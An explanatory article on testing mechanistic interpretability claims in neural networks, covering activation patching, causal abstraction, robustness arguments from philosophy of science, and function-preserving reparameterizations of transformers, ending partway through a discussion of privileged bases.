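# Testing whether a causal mechanism in a neural network survives a change of layer, unit, model or coordinates

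## What a mechanistic claim says and how interventions test it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers change part of a trained network's internal state and observe what happens to the output. The result is usually a mechanistic claim, a statement that a named part of the network causes a named behaviour in a stated way. Every such claim depends on choices the researcher made beforehand: which layer to look at, how to divide that layer into parts, which axes to use for its numbers, and which of the many networks that perform the same task to study. If the claim describes a real cause, other choices should give the same causal result or one that differs predictably.

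*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic", the broadest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. The narrowest requires a causal explanation in terms of the network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, as well as correlations, such as the finding that some internal value is high whenever a text mentions Paris. An example of a claim that qualifies is that language models that continue the string ABABA with B do so using two sets of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One set locates an earlier A, and the other picks up the letter that came after it.

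### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard description. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. If h(l−1) is the stream that enters layer l, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

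h′(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′(l) + MLP(h′(l))

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the positions in the text and uses them to bring information from those positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices.

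After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to produce one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token. Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so its final value is the sum of the input embedding and everything they wrote. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, shows that the logits are linear in this sum as long as the rescaling factor stays constant. A researcher can therefore calculate each component's contribution to a logit.

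A unit is whatever the researcher treats as one variable of the network. It can be a part of the architecture, such as a head, neuron or MLP, or something else the researcher chooses, such as a subspace of the residual stream or a feature that a second network has learned to extract.

### Activation patching

The most common experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had when the network ran on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of one model:

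1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the right continuation is Paris, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records how it now favours Rome.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value from the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual.

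If the patched run moves the output back towards Paris, the component carried something on which the choice of city depends. To put a number on this, experimenters usually take the logit difference (LD), here the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome, and divide the recovery by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

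Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 5 and the patch recovers 3 of it, so the normalised effect is 3/5, or 0.6. The score is 0 if the patch recovers none of the gap and 1 if it recovers all of it. Some attention heads consistently lower the logit difference, so restoring one of them gives a negative score. Restoring many helpful components without the harmful ones can give a score above 1.

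A positive score can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the corrupted model puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so any patch that damages the model and flattens its output will raise the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that left the model indifferent between the two cities would lift the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.2, although it restored no information about the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately avoids this mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to measures based on probability or rank. Adding 2 to a logit may change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and the rank of the right answer changes only when that answer overtakes another one.

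Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is called noising. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one is called denoising. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to keep it. The two can give different results for the same component. If a component C needs the correct signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either A or B is enough, and corrupting just one has no visible effect. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, the first when a later head depends on an earlier one and the second when the network contains backup heads. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

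Someone who denoises only one component can also find the last step of a circuit and miss the earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the behaviour completely, because the value saved in the clean run already depends on what the head copied.

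Ablation, an older and cruder method than patching, replaces a component's contribution with something uninformative. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes its value on some other input, which makes it the same operation as noising. McGrath and colleagues drew their substitutes from 15 alternative prompts because the effect varies a good deal from one substitute to another. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, so zero ablation can put a network into states that real text never produces. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score answers during training, classifies zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

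Ablation also destroys all the information in a component at once, whereas patching can change one part of it. An activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" may reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a location. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while one from an Italian translation of the original sentence changes only the language. However, patching cannot detect any component that does the same thing for both prompts.

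How a researcher corrupts the prompt can change the result considerably. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. One method swaps the subject for another of the same kind, as with the two landmarks. The other adds strong random noise to the subject's embedding. When they patched MLPs in windows of five neighbouring layers, noise produced a clear peak in effects around layer 16, while the swap produced hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. They suggest, on what they describe as tentative evidence, that noise disrupts the network's normal workings. They do not dismiss results obtained with noise, and the swap gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. A normalised effect of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the prompt was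 corrupted.

### Direct and total effects

In the patched run, everything downstream of the patched component is free to respond. The experiment thus measures a total effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher alters the component and resets all other activations to the values they had before. McGrath and colleagues write both with the do-operator, the usual notation for an intervention. For a component Z, an output Y and an input u:

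total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Here z′ is the new value of Z, and M is all the other internal variables, which keep their ordinary values m(u). Suppose head A directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds 1 more because of A's output. If a researcher ablates A and holds B at its old value, the logit difference falls by 2, so the direct effect is −2. If B is allowed to change too, the logit difference falls by 3, so the total effect is −3. The total effect can also be smaller in magnitude than the direct effect, for instance when later layers partly make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

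Estimating the direct effect in a transformer takes little compute, because it only requires multiplying the change in the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the rescaling factor held constant. Only a component at the same token position as the prediction can have a direct effect, since information from any other position has to pass through an attention head first. A related technique, path patching, lets a patch reach only one chosen later component, which separates the routes by which an effect travels.

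An older paper by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, uses the same words differently. It borrowed them from the study of medical treatments, where a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin that affects the disease too. The intervention in this paper changes the text. After "The nurse said that", a version of GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the proportional change that remains when the text changes but a chosen neuron is held at its old value. The indirect effect is the proportional change when the text stays the same but the neuron is given the value it would have had after the text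 changed. Since later parts of the network can respond to that neuron, this indirect effect is what McGrath and colleagues would call the neuron's total effect.

### Swaps that test an algorithm

Patching can establish that a component matters and still leave open what it computes. To test a claim about the computation, researchers write down a simple algorithm and check whether interventions on the algorithm predict the results of interventions on the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the theory behind this and illustrate it with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, x1 to x4, each of them a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The output is True if both pairs match or neither does:

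(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first pair matches, Y2 records whether the second pair matches, and the output records whether Y1 and Y2 are equal. A network could solve the task another way, so correct answers alone do not show that it contains anything like Y1 or Y2.

The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on a source input and copies the value of one variable from that run into a run on a base input. For example, if the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so Y1 is True, Y2 is False and the output is False. In the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), Y2 is True. Copying that value into the base run makes both variables True, so the output becomes True. The base input alone does not predict this output, because the two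 shapes in its second half are still different.

Geiger and colleagues then make the same swap in a small network whose weights they set by hand. It represents each shape by two numbers, (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle and (−0.812, 0.456) for the square. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons, four for each pair of shapes. Each group of four holds the differences between the two shapes' numbers, taken in both directions, with negative values set to zero. The second group holds 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123 for the triangle and square in the base, and four zeros for the two triangles in the source. Geiger and colleagues write the four zeros into the base run, let the network finish, and report that its output also changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicts.

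The swap requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the algorithm. Here the map assigns the first four hidden neurons to Y1 and the other four to Y2. A pattern of activations translates to True if the inputs that produce it make the variable True. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if matching interventions on the two always have matching results. The abstraction fails before any swap if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, because the translation is then not well defined. The map is known in advance for the network built by hand, but the researcher has to find one for a trained network, often by learning a rotation of the activations. The result then depends partly on how flexible the map is allowed to be.

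Trained networks seldom match an algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to combine a base with a single source. The handcrafted network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, and also on the 531,441 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from two different sources, so its IIA is 1.

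The measure needs a baseline, because activations with no causal role can still score well above zero. Suppose a network solves the task perfectly and a researcher swaps activations that do not affect its output. The output stays the same, which agrees with the algorithm whenever Y2 has the same value in base and source. With shapes drawn at random, a pair matches one time in three, so the two Y2 values coincide with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. An IIA of about 0.56 on this task is therefore consistent with the swapped activations having no causal role.

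The choice of swaps also affects IIA, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not determine which interventions a researcher should evaluate. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the two can differ, using a network that answers every input correctly but departs from the algorithm under swaps, so the abstraction fails for the alignment being tested.

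### The parts of a claim, and what can change around it

A full mechanistic claim has four parts. An invented example is that, in prompts about landmarks, the output of a middle-layer MLP at the last token of the landmark's name carries the landmark's identity, and restoring that output recovers 0.6 of the logit difference between the right city and a wrong one.

The behaviour is the choice of city on a specific set of prompts. Patching gives no information about other prompts, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda stress.

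The location is the MLP output at that layer and token. Patching works best here, although Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The variable is the identity of the landmark. To identify it, a researcher has to vary the corrupted prompt or swap activations and compare the results with an algorithm's predictions. For example, a good model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer and moves the correct name from second to first place in the opening clause. Exchanging the names throughout also makes "John" correct, but the correct name stays in second place. A component that carries only the position will therefore show an effect in the first case but not in the second. According to *Causal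 Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a verified alignment establishes both what information an activation holds and what role it plays in the behaviour.

The effect size, 0.6, is specific to the metric, corruption method and direction of patching used. Sizes for different components need not add up to 1. For example, if either of two components is sufficient, each has a size of 1 when a researcher restores it alone.

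Researchers can then test the same claim under four kinds of change. A change of coordinates expresses the activations along different axes and adjusts the weights to compensate, so every output stays the same. A change of units alters what counts as one variable, for instance a learned feature instead of a neuron. A change of layer moves the intervention to an earlier or later point in the same network. A change of model replaces the network with one from another training run or one of a different size or design.

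## Why persistence under change is taken as evidence

If a researcher changes one of the choices behind a patching result and the result stays the same, that choice probably did not produce it. As an argument for a real cause, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A result that is an artefact of one description will probably disappear when the description changes.
2. A result that reflects a real cause will probably persist, either unchanged or altered in a way the researcher can predict.
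3. Persistence is therefore more likely if the cause is real than if the result is an artefact, so observing it favours the real cause.

In the earlier example, restoring a middle-layer MLP output recovers 0.6 of the logit difference between two cities. If that output carries the landmark's identity, the identity also enters the residual stream. Restoring the whole stream at the same token just after that layer should then also move the answer towards the right city. If restoring the stream has no effect, the original result or its interpretation is probably wrong.

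Both premises have exceptions. A patch that merely damages the corrupted model can raise the logit difference at many layers, so moving to another layer may not expose the mistake. A real cause can also seem to disappear when it is described in poorly chosen units. If the network spreads a variable over hundreds of neurons, patching any one of them may have no measurable effect. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often real causes pass a given check and how often artefacts do.

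### Where the argument comes from

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a general philosophical account in which a result is robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. For him, robustness analysis also includes finding the limits within which they agree and explaining the cases where they do not. Its purpose is to separate real objects from what he calls "artifacts of perspective". One of his examples is the distinction between shape, which people can both see and feel, and colour, which they can only see. Seventeenth-century philosophers placed shape in the object and colour in the observer.

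Wimsatt supports this with simple probability. If each step in a chain of reasoning fails with probability p, a chain of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. If m independent routes lead to the same conclusion and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. With p = 0.1, a ten-step chain is sound only about 35% of the time, whereas three independent routes all fail one time in a thousand.

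The philosopher James Woodward uses invariance differently. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), a relationship between two variables is causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the first variable. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The force a spring exerts stays proportional to how far someone stretches it until the spring deforms. A relationship can therefore be causal in this sense even if it holds only over a limited range, or if there is only one way to detect it.

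Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn invariance into a statistical method for finding causes. They assume that someone has measured a target Y and a number of candidate causes X in several environments, for instance in normal cells and in cells with various genes knocked out. If S is the set of direct causes of Y, then in every environment e:

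Y(e) = g(X_S(e), ε(e))

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the causes. This holds as long as no intervention acts on Y, and the main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences Y. The method tests every set of candidate variables, discards the sets for which the relationship changes between environments, and keeps only the variables common to all the remaining sets. The researcher does not need to know what the interventions were.

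In one example from Peters and colleagues, the activity of the yeast gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in the normal data. The difference was no longer significant once they took the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account, so that gene passed the test as a possible cause. The method depends on the environments being different. If they are all identical, the relationship can't change between them, and with normally distributed data every set of candidates passes.

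Wimsatt varies the means of detection, Woodward varies the cause, and Peters and colleagues vary the circumstances in which the cause operates. Replacing neurons with learned features is the kind of change Wimsatt had in mind. Patching is Woodward's kind of test, and repeating a patch on a new type of prompt is closest to the method of Peters and colleagues. Agreement between descriptions cannot replace intervention. Classifiers trained on three different layers might all identify the landmark from the activations, but their agreement would not show that the network uses this information.

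### What three passes are worth

Suppose that a check passes with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is real and 0.3 if it is an artefact, and that the researcher initially considers the two equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the checks = odds before × P(results | real) / P(results | artefact)

Suppose a mechanism is equally likely to be real or an artefact, and that a real mechanism passes a check with probability 0.9 and an artefact with probability 0.3. Passing one check multiplies the odds that the mechanism is real by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. If three checks are independent, a real mechanism passes all of them with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and an artefact with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Passing all three therefore raises the odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96.

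Now suppose that any artefact that passes one check passes all three, perhaps because all three use the same flawed metric. The probability that an artefact passes all three is then 0.3 instead of 0.027. The odds that the mechanism is real are 0.729/0.3, or 2.43 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71, lower than the 0.75 after a single pass. The second and third checks cannot expose an artefact that passed the first, but a real mechanism could still have failed them by chance, so passing them is slight evidence against the mechanism being real.

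A failed check can be just as informative as a passed one. Starting from even odds, if the checks are independent and the mechanism passes two and fails one, the odds are 3 × 3 × (0.1/0.7), or about 1.3 to 1, and the probability is only 0.56. A researcher who has searched through hundreds of components for one with a large effect should start with lower odds. If the initial probability is 1%, three independent passes raise it only to about 21%.

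### The independence objection

These figures show why philosophers have concentrated their criticism of robustness arguments on independence. Wimsatt warned that researchers often wrongly assume it, and his main example is the debate about group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found that group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he examined the models, he found five common but biologically unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five.

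*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a similar failure in microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which they had observed with both light and electron microscopes and after several kinds of chemical treatment. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact, and the methods that seemed to confirm it shared a sample preparation technique. A shared weakness does not make the conclusion false, however. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could transfer traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein, but the conclusion was correct.

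Using different instruments or theories is also not sufficient. Stegenga and Menon show that the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied, as in the calculation above, if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. In their example of what can go wrong, a murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. They admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common in science.

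One reply is that good robustness arguments do not need this much independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives the example of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of small particles in a liquid. Robert Brown first saw it in 1827 in pollen from one plant and thought it might be peculiar to that plant. He then saw it in pollen from other plants, which ruled out that explanation, and later in powdered minerals, which ruled out any force specific to living things. These experiments had a lot in common, so a fault in one would have been a reason to distrust the others, but each new one was useful because it eliminated a particular explanation. Schupbach therefore proposes to define the diversity of evidence by the explanations it can distinguish between.

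Stegenga and Menon still consider probabilistic independence a good account of one kind of diversity. However, they agree with Schupbach that it does not justify the large boost in confidence many people expect from robustness, and they add that scientists often cannot tell whether independence holds. They also accept that methods can safely share an assumption that is very well established.

A related defence, which *Derivational Robustness and Independence* attributes to Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), concerns theoretical models that all contain unrealistic simplifications. Any of these simplifications could be responsible for a result, but if the result can be derived without some of them, those ones are not responsible. This defence still requires the simplifications to be independent of one another.

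Schupbach's approach is more practical for interpretability. A researcher who has patched three layers using the same prompts, corruption method and metric should next change whichever of these is most likely to have produced the result by itself. In the example with dependent checks, passing the first check gives a probability of 0.75. Passing a different check that the surviving artefacts pass only 30% of the time would raise the probability to 0.9, which passing two more checks with the same flaw cannot do.

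### Saying what should persist

A persistence check also needs a definite quantity that is supposed to persist. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often leave this quantity implicit, and that researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference. Their proposal has four parts, which can be applied to the landmark example:

- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. Here it is the average normalised effect of restoring the MLP output over a specified set of prompts.
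- The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate it. Here these are patches between prompts that differ only in the landmark.
- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes both the landmark and the city, so an MLP output that carries only the city would give the same results.
- The conditions for transport state when the effect should hold in a new setting, such as other prompts or another model, given how that setting differs from the original one.

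A new intervention can split an equivalence class. If the prompt asks when a building was constructed, a patch from the Louvre to the Eiffel Tower changes the landmark but not the city. An effect on the answer would then rule out the possibility that the patched output carries only the city. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

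They also distinguish three levels of causal claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim at the lowest level is that certain activations correlate with refusal. A claim at the next level is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A claim at the highest level concerns a single case, for example whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

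In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the level of evidence for each. They found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, though those claims may still be true. The comparison depends on assigning common verbs such as "encodes" to a level of evidence, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use these verbs by convention, without intending the stronger meaning.

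Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such guarantees. A 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and others recommends judging methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. This requirement is reasonable, but they have not yet shown that claims stated in their terms hold up better in new settings. They leave testing whether their framework can predict failures in advance to future work.

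### What each change can show

A claim about the function a network computes must survive any change of coordinates that leaves every output the same. For example, suppose an MLP neuron's activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. If a researcher doubles the weights leading into the neuron and halves the weights leading out, its activation doubles but the network's output stays the same. A claim that another neuron matters most because its activation is the largest may now be false. That claim may still be true of the weights that training produced, but it isn't about the function.

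The normalised effect of patching the neuron, however, must stay the same, because the doubled activation and the halved weights cancel out. An artefact would pass this check as surely as a real mechanism, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing does not change the odds that the mechanism is real. Similarly, comparing identical environments rules out nothing in the method of Peters and colleagues. The check can still reveal a programming error. Pietro Barbiero and others give the basic idea behind this kind of symmetry in a 2026 paper. If two internal descriptions produce the same behaviour, any difference between the explanations based on them comes from the choice of description. Joshi and colleagues, who discuss the paper, object that focusing on symmetries that people find interpretable could hide structures that matter to how the model works.

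Changes of unit and layer test predictions about one network, and the result can be evidence whether the effect persists or disappears. If the landmark's identity is in the MLP output, patching a learned feature that captures this identity should have a similar effect. Failure counts against the claim, but it may have another explanation, such as a feature that captures the variable poorly. When the layer changes, the claim itself may predict that the effect disappears. Once attention heads have copied the landmark's identity to the end of the prompt, patching the landmark's own position may do nothing. The researcher therefore has to say beforehand at which layers the effect should persist.

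These checks must also be able to fail. Wimsatt cites the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who wanted to make sure that tests did not agree merely because they were insensitive to the variable under study. Joshi and colleagues note that in interpretability, automated methods for describing learned features can give high scores even to random structure. Researchers can estimate how often a check passes when no mechanism is present by running it on randomly chosen components or on an untrained network. In the probability example, the measured rate would replace the assumed 0.3.

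A change of model tests how general the claim is. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes describing one network from making a claim about a population of networks. Failure to find the same mechanism in a second model is direct evidence against a claim about language models in general. It does not refute an original claim about only the first model, because the second may solve the task in another way. Finding the mechanism in the second model extends the claim's scope and makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but a biased method could produce the same result in both.

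The result of such a comparison also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott suggests that two mechanisms could correspond in their function, position in the network, connections to other components, geometry, or when they appear in training. He examined attention heads that focus on the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia language models, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably more. A claim about when they develop would therefore generalize across these models better than a claim about where they are.

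## Changing the coordinates while the function stays fixed

A function-preserving reparameterization is a change of weights that alters a network's internal coordinates but none of its outputs. The earlier example, doubling the weights into an MLP neuron and halving the weights out of it, is one such change. Which changes are possible depends on the architecture and the part of the network.

### Coordinate changes that an architecture permits

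The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, a 2026 paper on combining trained models, writes the MLP and its reordered version as follows:

MLP(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁′ = W₁P,  b₁′ = b₁P,  W₂′ = PᵀW₂

Here φ is the activation function and P is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of the neurons. The new weights give the same output for every input.

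Whether neurons can also be rescaled depends on the activation function φ. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive factor c if its outgoing weights are divided by c, because φ(cx) = cφ(x). This fails for GELU, a smoother function, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lists only permutations for GELU layers. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply the activated numbers by a second set that has passed through no activation function. Each number in the second set can be multiplied by any nonzero factor if the corresponding outgoing weights are divided by it. In all these designs, the neurons generally can't be rotated without changing the function, because φ acts on each number separately.

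Attention heads allow much more. A head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at each position it can attend to, and the inner product of the two determines how much attention that position receives. For any invertible matrix Λ:

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk

Suppose a head has two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. A change of coordinates can turn them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, and turn every query (a, b) into (a, b − a). The query's inner products with the two keys are still a and b. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom to change coordinates between a head's value and output matrices, and adds that the heads can be reordered.

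These changes also affect gradients. If a researcher multiplies a head's query weights by c and divides its key weights by c, the gradients for the query weights are divided by c and those for the key weights are multiplied by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

The residual stream can rotate if the network uses RMSNorm, a step that divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so the order of rotating and normalizing makes no difference:

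RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x)

An orthogonal matrix Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a network computes the same function if every matrix that writes to the residual stream is multiplied by Q and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by Qᵀ. They used this to compress models by choosing a suitable rotation and then deleting the least important coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their tests. *QuaRot* (2024) applies the same kind of rotation so that models can run with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying everything written to the stream by the same positive number also has practically no effect on the output, because RMSNorm divides it out.

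After normalizing, real RMSNorm layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which ties the computation to particular axes. Moving the gains into the next weight matrix removes this dependence. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, reports that if the gains stay where they are, the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that preserve the function are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Coordinates with equal gains at every normalization step could also be rotated among themselves, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

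LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a permitted rotation has to leave that direction in place. If the gains are left untouched, the only permitted changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of all of them at once. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network with the same outputs.

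Even the small group, which contains only reorderings and sign flips, matters to anyone who identifies coordinates by number. In one of Sweeney's tests, random reordering and sign flips changed the effects of steering vectors (vectors added to the stream to alter behaviour) by less than 10⁻⁴ when he transformed the vectors in the same way, but the ten largest coordinates before and after had no index in common. He also transferred a small weight update for classifying sentence sentiment. Its accuracy was 0.945 in the original model and 0.944 in the relabelled one, but 0.523 when he reordered the coordinates and ignored the signs, about the same as without the update.

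### A worked example

Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1) and the readout is w = (2, −1). The output is their inner product, 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Setting the first coordinate of h to zero changes the output to −1, a drop of 6.

Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees anticlockwise changes the activation to (1.41, 2.83) and the readout to (2.12, 0.71), but the output is still 5. Setting the activation's first coordinate to zero now lowers the output by only 3, to 2. Both experiments can be described as "zero coordinate 1", but they remove different parts of h. In the original coordinates, the second experiment removes the part along (1, −1).

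After the rotation, the original first axis points along (0.71, 0.71). The rotated activation has a component of 3 in that direction. Removing that component leaves (−0.71, 0.71) and lowers the output by 6 to −1, the same drop as before the rotation. The direction is equivariant, meaning it changes with the coordinates by a known rule, and the effect of removing it is invariant.

Rescaling the axes causes a different problem. If we double the first coordinate of the original activation and halve the second, the activation becomes (6, 0.5), and the readout has to become (1, −2) to keep the output at 5. A steering vector v = (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5).

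| Quantity | Original axes | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Rise in output when v is added | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of v and w | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Fall in output when the component of h along v is removed | 2 | 2.88 |

Adding v has the same effect in both cases. The cosine changes because stretching alters angles. The last row also changes because it splits h into a part along v and a part perpendicular to v, and stretching changes which directions are perpendicular. RMSNorm rules out this stretching in the residual stream because it would change the length the network divides by, but the architecture allows it when h is a query and w is a key.

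Patching a whole vector avoids these problems. In the landmark example, restoring an entire MLP output has the same normalised effect in any permitted coordinates, because the experiment copies every coordinate at once. The effect of restoring only one coordinate of that output depends on which permitted coordinates are used.

### Axes that training favours

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. When individual axes have a special role like this, researchers say that the model has a privileged basis. The neurons of an MLP have one by design, because of the activation function, but nothing comparable in the architecture explains it for the residual stream. If rotations make no difference to the function, we might expect a trained model's residual stream to have no preferred axes, with each feature pointing in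 an arbitrary direction and contributing a little to every coordinate.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test text. Since that threshold was arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are common. The coordinates of a vector made up of many features in random directions should look normally distributed. The kurtosis of the real activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values depended on the axes.

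Elhage and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike left these values as common as before, or slightly more so. They also considered rounding errors, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating every matrix of the finished model hardly changed its test loss of about 3.02.

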